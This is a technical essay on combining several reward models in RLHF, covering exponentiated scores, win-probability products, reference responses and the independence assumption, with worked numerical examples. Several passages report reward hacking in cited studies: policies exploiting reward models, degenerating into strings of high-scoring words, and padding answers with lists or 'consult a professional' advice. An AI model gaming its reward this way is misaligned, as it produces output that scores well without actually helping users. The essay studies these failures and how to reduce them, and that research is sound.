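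Removing the differences in consistency is harder. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) has a neat method for this: show every annotator the same pair of items. If an annotator picks the worse item with probability $P$, their consistency is

$$\hat\kappa = \ln\Big(\frac{1}{P} - 1\Big)$$

in units of that pair's utility gap. Groups that pick the better item 95% and 73% of the time get values of about 2.9 and 1.0, and using these as the temperatures $t_i$ puts both groups on one scale. The catch is that the method assumes the gap is equally large for everyone. Groups with different values may well not satisfy this, and their choices can't reveal whether they do. Assuming a value of $\kappa$ and hoping for the best has its own risks, since *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating annotators' consistency is particularly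 harmful when inferring rewards.

### Overconfident reward models

A reward model can also distort the unit by itself. If it predicts 95% agreement on comparisons where labellers actually agree 82% of the time, its score gaps are about 3 points when they should be 1.5, and it gets twice the weight it should. The developer can fix this fairly easily by checking the predictions on comparisons held out from training and choosing the $t_i$ that makes the predictions match the observed frequencies, which is 2 here.

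*Judging with Confidence* (2025) addresses a similar problem in language models that act as judges. It trains them to state the probability that people prefer one response to another, and proves that the optimal judge under its training rewards reports the true probability (clipped near 0 and 1 for one of the rewards). This calibration removes overconfidence but not annotator noise, because the noise is part of the preference frequencies that the judge learns to match.

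A temperature can't correct some distortions. The 2023 survey describes a noise model from Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random, so even a vastly better response wins at most 95% of its comparisons. Converting the win rates of individual pairs into score gaps without allowing for this would turn a true gap of 1 point into 0.89 and a true gap of 6 points into 2.9, and no single $t_i$ can undo both errors.

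*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that when a language model judge reverses its verdict on a close pair, the error is noise that the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that averages out, whereas errors on clear-cut pairs compress the whole scale. In a product of strengths, a disastrous response would then lose less utility than it should.

### Training on a sum already multiplies exponentials

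Anyone who trains a language model on a sum of rewards with a KL penalty is already multiplying exponentiated scores. The proof is short, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives it for a single reward. Fix a prompt and let $R(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(y)$. The task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that sum to one and maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

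With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and absorbing the constants into the normalisation gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\prod_i \big(e^{r_i(y)}\big)^{w_i/\beta}.$$

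The optimal policy is the reference policy multiplied by a product of strengths, each raised to the power $w_i/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles every exponent. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes how researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language model fine-tuning arrived at it largely independently.

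The factors don't have to come from one training run. A policy $\pi_i$ trained only on $r_i$ has, at its optimum, $\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}} \propto e^{r_i/\beta}$, so the policy for the weighted sum is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{w_i}.$$

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this formula to predict what training on a combined reward would produce, without doing the training. It applies the formula one token at a time, which is an approximation. Compared with policies trained directly on the combined rewards, its predictions recovered most of the gain in reward, often with errors about as large as the difference between two training runs. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also trains one policy per reward and combines them by adding their token-level logits, with an additional policy for behaviour that the rewards discourage.

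The experiments in *PoEM* also show that real training doesn't always preserve the unit. Two of its training recipes discard the scale of the reward, so a policy trained on a combined reward moves about as far from the reference policy as one trained on a single reward, however large the scores are. Hamidieh and colleagues add a separate strength setting to correct for this. They also standardise each reward by its spread before mixing. These rewards are rule-based measures of things like readability, so no annotators are involved. But if a developer standardised reward model scores this way, the unit would be the spread of the scores instead of annotator noise, and Edgeworth's argument would no longer apply.

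### Where the arbitrary zero comes back

The offset $C(x)$ is harmless as long as the exponentials are only multiplied together. It returns when someone adds them up, for example to get an average over prompts before multiplying:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{r_i(x,y)+C_i(x)}\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[e^{C_i(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{r_i(x,y)}\big]\Big].$$

Each prompt now has a weight of $e^{C_i(x)}$, which the comparison data can't determine and differs between reward models. Suppose policy P's responses have an average helpfulness strength of 4 on a cooking question and 1 on a legal question, and policy Q's have 2 on both. P's average over the two questions is higher, at 2.5 to Q's 2. Adding 2 points to all helpfulness scores for the legal question changes none of the model's predictions, but it multiplies those strengths by 7.4, so Q's average becomes higher, at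 8.4 to P's 5.7. If the two policies are equally harmless, the ranking of their products reverses too. Taking logarithms before averaging over prompts avoids the problem, because the offsets then add the same constant to every policy's total.

Fine-tuning on the product of exponentials as the reward causes the same problem. If the offsets for a prompt add up to 3, the reward for that prompt is 20 times larger while the KL penalty stays the same, as if $\beta$ were divided by 20 for that prompt alone. The average product also favours policies whose scores vary widely, as it did with unexponentiated utilities. A policy whose scores sum to 0 or 6 equally often has an average product of 202, compared with 55 for a policy whose scores always sum to 4.

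### Park and colleagues' family of rules

Another way of adding exponentials is to average them across reward models. Park and colleagues combine the reward models of $N$ users with the log-mean-exp rule

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

and define $\text{Agg}_0$ as the ordinary mean, which the formula approaches as $\alpha$ goes to zero. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity the largest term dominates and the rule approaches the maximum score. As it goes to minus infinity the rule approaches the minimum. Take two responses with scores (0, 3) and (1.4, 1.4). The first wins at $\alpha = 0$, by 1.5 to 1.4, but at $\alpha = -1$ the second wins by 1.4 to 0.64.

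In terms of the strengths $e^{r_i}$, the rule is the logarithm of a power mean. It is therefore Moulin's family of sums of powers again, applied to the strengths, and $\alpha = 0$ gives their product.

Park and colleagues state that only this family satisfies their six axioms (apart from rules that give the same rankings). One of these is translation independence, which they print with a separate shift for each person. The family satisfies this axiom if everyone's scores shift by the same amount $c$, since $\text{Agg}_\alpha$ also rises by $c$. It fails with separate shifts, because a shift of $c_i$ multiplies person $i$'s term by $e^{\alpha c_i}$. In the example above, adding 5 to the first model's scores turns the responses into (5, 3) and (6.4, 1.4). This reverses the order at $\alpha = -1$, where the first response now wins by 3.6 to 2.1. At $\alpha = 0$ the first response still wins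 by 0.1. In general, only $\alpha = 0$ satisfies the axiom with separate shifts, as we would expect from d'Aspremont and Gevers' theorem about sums.

Using a negative $\alpha$ to protect the worst-off user requires a common zero for all users' scores, which Bradley-Terry scores lack because their offsets differ from model to model. The effect of $\alpha$ also depends on the unit of the scores, since doubling every score changes the ranking in the same way as doubling $\alpha$.

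Another of the six axioms, the Pigou-Dalton principle, favours more equal rewards when the total is unchanged. Positive values of $\alpha$ violate it. At $\alpha = 1$, scores of (0, 3) give 2.4, while the more equal (1.5, 1.5) gives only 1.5. The mean is the same for both, so it satisfies the principle only in a weak form.

The same paper connects these rules to opinion pooling, the study of how to merge several people's probabilities into one set. Here each labeller gives a probability to every candidate answer. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the labellers' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. If one labeller gives two answers 80% and 20%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the pooled probabilities are 62% and 38%. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to several options, labeller $i$'s probability for answer $a$ is

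$$P_i(a) = \frac{e^{r_i(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{r_i(a')}}.$$

The denominator is the same for all answers, so it cancels when the geometric means are rescaled, and the pooled probabilities are those of a single labeller whose reward is the average of the $r_i$. Geometric pooling is therefore the product of the strengths, each raised to the power $1/N$. It is also externally Bayesian, which means that updating on new evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. An identity in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) implies that the geometric mixture is also the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to the individual distributions.

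Park and colleagues extend the connection to every $\alpha$, but their proof needs an extra assumption. It replaces each labeller's denominator with one shared constant, on the grounds that everyone's rewards have a common bound, but a common bound doesn't make the denominators equal. For example, rewards of (0, 0) and (0, 3) have the same minimum, yet their denominators are 2 and about 21. The assumption is unnecessary at $\alpha = 0$ because the constants cancel.

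The paper's experiments combined rewards for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries using five values of $\alpha$. They don't show which value works best, because the paper gives sample summaries without scoring them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the paper among several attempts to make the aggregation rule explicit, and describes some of these connections as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

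More recent work supports different parts of the family. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding users' utilities using John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that society must maximise the sum of utilities if individuals and society all follow the axioms of expected utility, society treats everyone symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. That favours $\alpha = 0$, although treating people symmetrically presupposes a common unit, which noisy comparisons don't provide. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) keeps a range of power means, with exponents up to 1, but defines them only for strictly positive rewards. Strengths would qualify, but every exponent except zero would again require the reward models to share an origin.

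## What happens when each score becomes a probability of being preferred?

Exponentiated scores are positive, but multiplying them gives the same ranking as a weighted sum. Probabilities are positive too, and unlike exponentials they can't exceed 1, so a very high score on one reward has less room to make up for a low score on another. Since only the gap between two scores for the same prompt converts into a probability, a developer has to choose a reference response for each prompt and can then give any other response $y$ the utility

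$$p_i(y) = \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference's score. This is the probability, according to reward model $i$, that $y$ beats the reference.

In a short workshop paper, *Reward Model Aggregation*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used logical operations to combine reward models and found that the reference values mattered. Wang and colleagues (2024) derive the method in full.

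### Deriving the product from a definition of "good"

The derivation starts from a goal for fine-tuning: the trained model should write what the reference policy would write, but only the good responses. Let $G = 1$ if a judge considers a response good. By Bayes' rule, the reference policy's good responses have the distribution

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(G=1 \mid x,y).$$

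Wang and colleagues raise the last factor to the power $1/\beta$, so that they can adjust how strongly training favours good responses. Fine-tuning on a utility $u$ with a KL penalty leads to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u/\beta}$, and the two expressions match if

$$u(x,y) = \log P(G=1 \mid x,y).$$

If a reward model was trained on labels for single responses, the probability that a response is good is $\sigma(r)$. For a Bradley-Terry model, Wang and colleagues define a response as good if it beats the reference, so the log of that probability is $u = \log\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$.

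With several reward models, a response should be good on every property. Each model predicts only one property, so the models can't show how often a response is good on all of them at once. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgments on different properties are independent. The probabilities then multiply, and the utility is

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big) = \log \prod_i p_i(y).$$

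This is the logarithm of a Nash product in which each utility is a win probability.

Multiplying win probabilities can give a different result from summing raw scores. For example, two responses with win probabilities of (0.9, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.99) have the same summed logits, but their products are 0.81 and 0.446. At $\beta = 1$, training therefore favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

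The factor was much larger in practice, because the KL settings that Wang and colleagues list for the combined rewards correspond to exponents $1/\beta$ between about 9 and 70. At an exponent of 10, the factor of 1.8 grows to about 400. $p^{10}$ can be read as the probability that ten independent judges would all call a response good, so the models were trained toward a much stricter goal than the original one.

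The transformation also changes training when there is only one reward. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores favours the second by a factor of about 10, while training on log-probabilities favours it by a factor of 1.01. A person would barely notice the difference between the responses, and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

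### The reference takes over from the origin

The offset $C(x)$ no longer matters, because it shifts the scores of a response and its reference equally and so cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But the choice of reference can reverse a ranking, just as a choice of origin can. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and response B scores 5 and 0. If both references score 0, the product of the two probabilities is 0.78 for A and 0.50 for B, so A ranks higher. If the helpfulness reference scores 5 instead, the product is 0.04 for A and 0.25 for B, so B ranks higher.

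The slope of the log-sigmoid explains why:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_i}\log\sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big) = 1 - p_i.$$

An extra point on a reward model is worth the probability that the response loses to the reference on that model. For the response with win probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, an extra point is worth 0.55 on the first property and 0.01 on the second. Raising the reference score for a property makes the response more likely to lose on it, so this gives the property more weight.

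Wang and colleagues therefore treat the references as weights. They add the transformed rewards without further weighting, arguing that weights would have no clear interpretation. But weights do have one if exponents are read as numbers of judges. Doubling the weight on harmlessness is then like requiring two independent judges to find a response harmless.

The height of the references also determines what kind of rule this is. With two reward models and a reference score of $c$ on both, the reciprocal of the product is

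$$\frac{1}{p_1 p_2} = (1+e^{c-r_1})(1+e^{c-r_2}) = 1 + e^{c}\big(e^{-r_1}+e^{-r_2}\big) + e^{2c}\,e^{-(r_1+r_2)}.$$

The best response is the one that makes this smallest. If $c$ is very high, the last term dominates and the ranking is that of the raw sum $r_1 + r_2$. If $c$ is very low, the last term is negligible, and the ranking is that of

$$-\big(e^{-r_1}+e^{-r_2}\big).$$

This is a soft minimum because the lower score contributes the larger exponential. It gives the same ranking as Park and colleagues' rule with $\alpha = -1$.

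The same limits hold for any number of models, because $\log\sigma(z) = -\log(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is very negative and close to $-e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large. For example, the raw sum and the soft minimum rank the scores (0, 3) and (1.4, 1.4) in opposite orders. The product of win probabilities gives the same order as the soft minimum when the common reference is below about 3.9, and the same order as the raw sum when it is above.

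Using a common low reference assumes that the two models' scores are comparable. With separate references, the terms of the soft minimum become $e^{c_i - r_i}$, so raising one reference by a point multiplies that model's influence by about 2.7. With very high references, the $c_i$ only add a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. The theorem about sums would lead us to expect this, since the arbitrary zeros stop mattering only when the rule becomes a sum.

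A high reference therefore loses the extra penalty for low scores that is the reason for using a product. If two responses score (−3, −9) and (−6, −6) relative to the reference, the products of their probabilities are 5.9 and 6.1 in a million. These are nearly equal, even though the first response is much worse on one property.

### The unit matters and weights can't correct for it

Once the raw scores pass through a sigmoid, a change in their unit can't be undone by multiplying the resulting probabilities by a constant or raising them to a power. Multiplying every helpfulness probability by the same constant would leave the ranking by product unchanged, but a change of unit doesn't have that effect. Suppose the change multiplies each raw score $z$ by $a$, and that $\sigma(az) = k\,\sigma(z)$ for all $z$. Both sigmoids equal 0.5 at $z = 0$, so $k$ would have to be 1. But with $a = 2$ and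 $z = 1$, $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. The same check rules out $\sigma(az) = \sigma(z)^k$. If the scores were exponentiated instead, a developer could undo a change of unit by adjusting an exponent.

Suppose two reward models give one response scores of (1, 1), measured from the reference, and another response (0.3, 3). The products of their probabilities are 0.53 and 0.55, so the second response ranks higher. Doubling the first model's scores changes the pairs to (2, 1) and (0.6, 3) and the products to 0.64 and 0.62, so the first response ranks higher. Annotator noise sets the unit of the scores, so it can determine which response ranks higher.

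The method needs both a reference and a meaningful unit for the scores, but it works for every response. Even a response that scores below the reference has a positive win probability, whereas a product of gains over a reference only works for responses that score above it on every model. Weymark and Tsui's dictatorship theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns rules that don't depend on the unit.

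### How the method did in its first tests

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of the data to fine-tune T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, into a separate reward model for each property, and kept the other half for training the policy. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred helpfulness responses. They then trained it on the rewards for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty.

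The references differed from task to task. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that". A refusal is a poor standard of helpfulness, so for helpfulness they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and aimed for the 85th percentile of the scores. They trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, rather than reading the percentile off the samples. They assumed the scores followed a bell curve, so the mean plus 0.7 standard deviations stood for roughly the 75th percentile. The helpfulness reference is therefore a score that no actual response needs to have.

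When they combined the two rewards, they treated the references as weights and matched them to the best weights for the raw sum. They set both references at the median for picking the best of several samples, and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for fine-tuning. They acknowledge that further tuning might improve on these choices. Even with the transformation, they still had to search for weights, since the results for the weighted sum guided their choice of references.

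With a single reward, the transformed scores gave better results than raw scores at every distance from the starting model. This held under two separate evaluators, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons and a mid-sized PaLM 2 model that compared responses directly. The transformation also reduced two behaviors that had inflated models' scores, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

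To compare the combined rewards, Wang and colleagues counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The product of win probabilities produced more successes than the weighted sum, both in fine-tuning and when they picked the best of up to 191 samples. The sampling result is better evidence about multiplication, because picking from samples involves no training and leaves little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. They therefore attribute that gain mainly to requiring a response to be good on both properties. The gap was larger after heavy fine-tuning, but much of it arose because training on the raw sum had started to exploit the reward models.

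The evaluation is somewhat circular. When the references are the two medians, the product estimates the probability that a response beats both, and the evaluation counts how often responses do. A weighted sum isn't designed to estimate that probability, so it's unsurprising that it does worse on this measure. The experiment shows that the method achieves its stated goal even when a different reward model scores the responses, but it doesn't show that people would prefer those responses.

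Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the transformation separately, on helpfulness alone. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using raw scores, because a score of zero means a different level of quality for each prompt. If zero is too low a reference for a prompt, every response has a win probability near 1, so training has little to improve. If zero is too high, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and has little effect.

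### Later work on sigmoid-shaped rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared this transformation with a simpler one that skips the logarithm and uses the win probability itself as the reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on a single reward for one pass through roughly 33,000 examples. A language model then judged the trained models' answers on two standard benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measured how often they beat the starting model's answers, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench scored them from 0 to 10.

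| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log of win probability | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Win probability | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The KL penalty in this test was too weak to prevent the collapse with the raw score, where the model ended up writing strings of high-scoring words and long answers that missed the point. Wang and colleagues had varied the penalty, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. A third option, rescaling scores by their running minimum and maximum, reached a win rate of 67.0%, so the sigmoid may matter less than keeping the reward within bounds.

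Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards destabilise the critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward during training. If they are right, that is a reason to train on the product of win probabilities, which always lies between 0 and 1, rather than on the sum of their logarithms, which has no lower bound.

A bounded reward penalizes rare disasters only lightly. For example, one policy's responses might always have a product of 0.8, while another's have a product of 0.9 in 99% of cases and 0.000001 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average product, 0.89 to 0.80, but the first has the higher average logarithm, −0.22 to −0.24. Many developers would want the first policy for harmlessness. Fu and colleagues never combined several rewards, so their results don't show which objective works better when rewards are multiplied.

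They also found that the predicted win probability matched the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 but was a poor guide to quality above that. This supports multiplying probabilities over adding logits. Raising a win probability from 0.9 to 0.99 increases a product by only 10% but multiplies the odds by 11. A sum of logits therefore relies heavily on the range where the reward model is least trustworthy. A sigmoid without a reference did much worse than one with a reference, which agrees with the earlier ablation.

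The benefits of using win probabilities varied. On Qwen3-4B-Base, both raw scores and win probabilities worked, and with GRPO, a training method that has no critic, raw scores finished slightly ahead (a win rate of 0.84 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues describe the effect on the best achievable performance as limited. The main advantage was that developers had more time to stop training before quality dropped.

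Another follow-up dispenses with references for individual prompts. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from economics a utility function with a fixed threshold for each reward. With the best settings they found, it replaces the harmlessness score $r$ with

$$\begin{cases}\log(r+1) & \text{if } r > 0,\\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0,\end{cases}$$

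and adds the result to the raw helpfulness score. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model this way and compared it with one trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, it won 75% of the comparisons for harmlessness and 52% of those for helpfulness, although 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

A threshold of zero worked here, which is odd because a reference of zero hurt performance in the 2024 ablation. The offsets $C(x)$ may have varied little from prompt to prompt in this reward model, though its training doesn't guarantee that. The function also flattens more slowly than a log-sigmoid, so a badly placed zero does less damage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the function's shape, because negative harmlessness scores get double weight while the baseline uses equal weights.

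The results were also sensitive to the settings. Changing the slope below zero from 2 to 1 cut the helpfulness win rate to 7%, a drop that Maura-Rivero and colleagues traced to evasive answers.

### Win rates against many references

A single reference response may be unusually good or bad, so a developer may prefer to average over several. Fu and colleagues' formula does this with $M$ samples from the starting model:

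$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big).$$

The offset cancels in every term. In their tests, one reference worked about as well as ten, but those tests only measured the outcome of training on one reward. The difference can be large when ranking individual responses. If two references score 0 and 6, a response that scores 5 has an average win probability of 0.63. Against a single reference at their average score of 3, its win probability would be 0.88.

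Averaging also makes "good on every property" ambiguous. Suppose one reference is very helpful but harmful, the other is harmless but useless, and a candidate falls in between on both properties. It beats each reference on one property, so its average win rate on each property is 0.5, and the product is 0.25. But it never beats the same reference on both, so multiplying the results for each reference first and then averaging gives 0. The two calculations measure different things, and a developer has to decide which to use.

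One can also count wins instead of averaging probabilities. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) define a response's calibrated reward as the share of the reference policy's responses that it outscores, with ties counting as half. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves this share unchanged, so it does not depend on the scores' zero or unit. In experiments, they estimated the share from 100 samples per prompt. Their error bound implies that, with 95% probability, such estimates for all responses to a prompt are simultaneously within 0.14 of their true values.

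A product of counted win rates would therefore depend on neither arbitrary quantity. It escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, since the ranking depends partly on the scores of the reference policy's responses. This violation is milder than the Borda count's, because the ranking of two candidates depends on the reference policy and not on which other candidates the developer happened to sample. Taking more reference samples also reduces the role of chance.

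Counting has a serious drawback when rewards are combined, because it can turn small score differences into large differences in win rate. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, if no two responses have the same score, the win rates of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model. They consider this an advantage because it puts all reward models on one scale. But if every answer to a cooking question is harmless, and the harmlessness scores differ by at most 0.2 points, counted win rates still run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the product penalises the least harmless recipe as if it were dangerous. Applying the sigmoid to each score minus a reference score in the middle of that range gives probabilities between 0.475 and 0.525, which barely affect the ranking.

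Balashankar and colleagues tested their method on one objective at a time, using PaLM 2 models. Using the counted win rate directly as the reward gave better results than existing methods at a given KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar results on summarisation. Their analysis also suggests a way to interpret a product of win rates. A win rate raised to the power $N-1$ is the probability of outscoring $N-1$ independent samples, so the product of such powers is the probability of outscoring a separate set of $N-1$ samples on each property.

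### Zero is certain defeat and one half is parity

Under all of these conversions, a utility of zero means a response always loses, and a response as good as the reference has a utility of 0.5. With two reward models, the product of the reference's utilities is 0.25.

Multiplying win probabilities gives some protection against very low scores. No win probability exceeds 1, so a product can't be higher than its smallest factor. The reference's own product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so any response with a win probability below 0.25 on either property must rank below it, however good the response is on the other property. That cutoff corresponds to a score 1.1 points below the reference's. A sum of raw scores has no such cutoff.

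Above that level, the protection is weaker than it may seem. Win probabilities of (0.5, 0.99) have a product of 0.495, while (0.7, 0.7) have a product of 0.49. The first response scores higher even though it only matches the reference on one property and the second improves on both. In bargaining theory, a party that gains nothing over the disagreement point has zero utility, so the first response would have a product of zero. A win probability, however, is close to zero only when the response almost always loses to the reference.

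Counted win rates can reach zero, unlike the sigmoid. A response that scores below all 100 reference samples on one property has an estimated product of zero, whatever its other score. The method can't distinguish a response just below the worst sample from one far below it. A well-trained model's responses may all outscore every sample, in which case they tie with a win rate of 1.

### Does independence hold?

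The assumption is that once the prompt and response are fixed, a judgment about one property carries no information about the judgment on another. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be related across responses, as Wang and colleagues say explicitly, and there is plenty of evidence that the two conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that reward models trained on both objectives often did worse than models trained on one. They also identified neurons that promoted one behaviour and often suppressed the other. This conflict between objectives within a model is compatible with independent judgments of any given response, but it is a reason to train a separate reward model for each property, as Wang and colleagues did.

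What remains random once the response is fixed is the judge. If one randomly chosen person judges helpfulness and another, chosen separately, judges harmlessness, independence holds by design. If the same person judges both, it may well fail. Suppose half of all judges are lenient and approve of a response 90% of the time on each property, while the other half are strict and approve 10% of the time. Each property has an approval rate of 50%, so the product is 0.25. But the probability that one judge approves on both counts is

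$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}{2} = 0.41.$$

A chatbot's user is one person who cares about both properties, so this second quantity seems closer to what a developer wants. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets can't show how much the two quantities differ, because they label each comparison for only one property. To measure the difference, a developer would need the same people to judge the same responses on both properties.

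Even without such data, we can check whether the independence assumption could change a particular ranking. However the two properties are related, the probability of being good on both lies between $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. For win probabilities of (0.9, 0.9), the range is 0.80 to 0.90. For (0.45, 0.99), it is 0.44 to 0.45. The balanced response wins in every case, so the ranking in Wang and colleagues' example doesn't depend on the assumption. The assumption can matter when the responses are closer. The pair (0.7, 0.7) has a slightly higher product than (0.5, 0.95), 0.49 to 0.475, but the ranges are 0.40 to 0.70 and 0.45 to 0.50, so either could be better.

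Errors in the reward models are a separate and probably more common problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained for the same task made similar mistakes even when they were pretrained with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues built both of their reward models on T5-base, so these could share errors too. If a stylistic trick raises both win probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.36 to 0.81, a factor of 2.25. If it fooled only one model, the product would rise by a factor of 1.5. Independent human judgments wouldn't prevent this, because the error is in the models' predictions of those judgments.

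## What happens when a fixed constant is added to every score?

Exponentials and win probabilities both stretch some parts of a reward model's scale and compress others. A developer can instead leave the scale as it is and add a constant $c_i$ to every score from model $i$, large enough to make them all positive. The product is then

$$\prod_i \big(r_i(y) + c_i\big),$$

and a response has zero utility on model $i$ if it scores $-c_i$. Exponentiating puts that point at minus infinity, so a very large constant ought to give a similar ranking, and it does.

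### From a near-veto to a sum

Taking logarithms and pulling out the constants gives

$$\sum_i \log(c_i + r_i) = \sum_i \log c_i + \sum_i \frac{r_i}{c_i} - \frac12\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{c_i^2} + \dots$$

The first sum is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the constants are much larger than the scores, the squared terms have little effect, and the responses are ranked by a weighted sum of their scores with weights $1/c_i$. With scores between −5 and 5 and a constant of 500, each squared term is at most 0.5% of the corresponding linear one. A developer who adds 100 to the helpfulness scores and 300 to the harmlessness scores to make sure they are positive therefore makes helpfulness count three times as much as harmlessness.

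If all the models get the same large constant $c$, the geometric mean of a response's utilities is approximately

$$c + \text{mean}(r) - \frac{\text{variance}(r)}{2c},$$

where the mean and variance are taken across the models' scores for that response. The constant therefore sets a price on imbalance, and doubling it halves the price. The scores (1.4, 1.4) beat (0, 3) if $c$ is below 9.8 and lose if it is above.

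With a small constant, the price of a low score can be enormous. An extra point on model $i$ raises the log of the product at a rate of $1/(c_i + r_i)$. If scores run from $-b$ to $b$, a point at the bottom of the range is therefore worth

$$\frac{c+b}{c-b}$$

times as much as a point at the top. That ratio is 1.2 when $c$ is ten times $b$, 3 when it is twice $b$, and 21 when it is only 10% larger than $b$. In a sum it is always 1.

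Suppose the lowest score is −5 and the developer adds 5.01 to every score. A response with the best possible helpfulness score and the worst harmlessness score, (5, −5), then has a product of 10.01 × 0.01, or about 0.1. A response that is poor on both counts, (−4, −4), has a product of 1.02, about ten times as large. The lowest score from either reward model therefore comes close to ruling a response out, which may be what a developer wants for harmlessness.

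But the veto depends on very small differences in score. Raising a score from −5 to −4.9 multiplies that utility by 11, although labellers would prefer the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time. Raising it from 4.9 to 5 increases the utility by 1%. The product is therefore most sensitive to the reward model's errors at the bottom of the range.

The developer also has to know the lowest score in advance. If they choose the constant from a sample of responses and a later response scores −5.2, its utility is negative, and two negative utilities multiply to a positive number again. A sample can't rule this out, because the output of a neural network's final layer usually has no fixed lower limit.

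Fine-tuning adds a complication. For two models with the same constant, the product is

$$c^2 + c\,(r_1 + r_2) + r_1 r_2,$$

so raising $c$ from 100 to 1,000 makes the differences between responses about ten times larger, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Training on the logarithm has the opposite problem, because the differences shrink to about a tenth. The geometric mean largely avoids both. Otherwise, a developer who tries several constants has to tune $\beta$ again for each, or the comparison will mix up two effects.

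### One constant, many zeros

Bradley-Terry scores contain an arbitrary offset $C_i(x)$ for each prompt. When a developer adds a constant $c_i$ to every score, the total offset for a prompt is therefore $c_i + C_i(x)$, of which the developer can choose only $c_i$.

Suppose the constant is 10, and a model's scores run from −9 to −3 on a cooking question and from 20 to 26 on a legal question. Adding the constant gives utilities from 1 to 7 on the cooking question and from 30 to 36 on the legal question. When utilities are multiplied, an extra point on the cooking question counts 7 times as much at the bottom of the range as at the top, but on the legal question it counts only 1.2 times as much. Multiplying therefore comes close to letting a low score veto a response on the cooking question, while on the legal question it works much like adding the scores.

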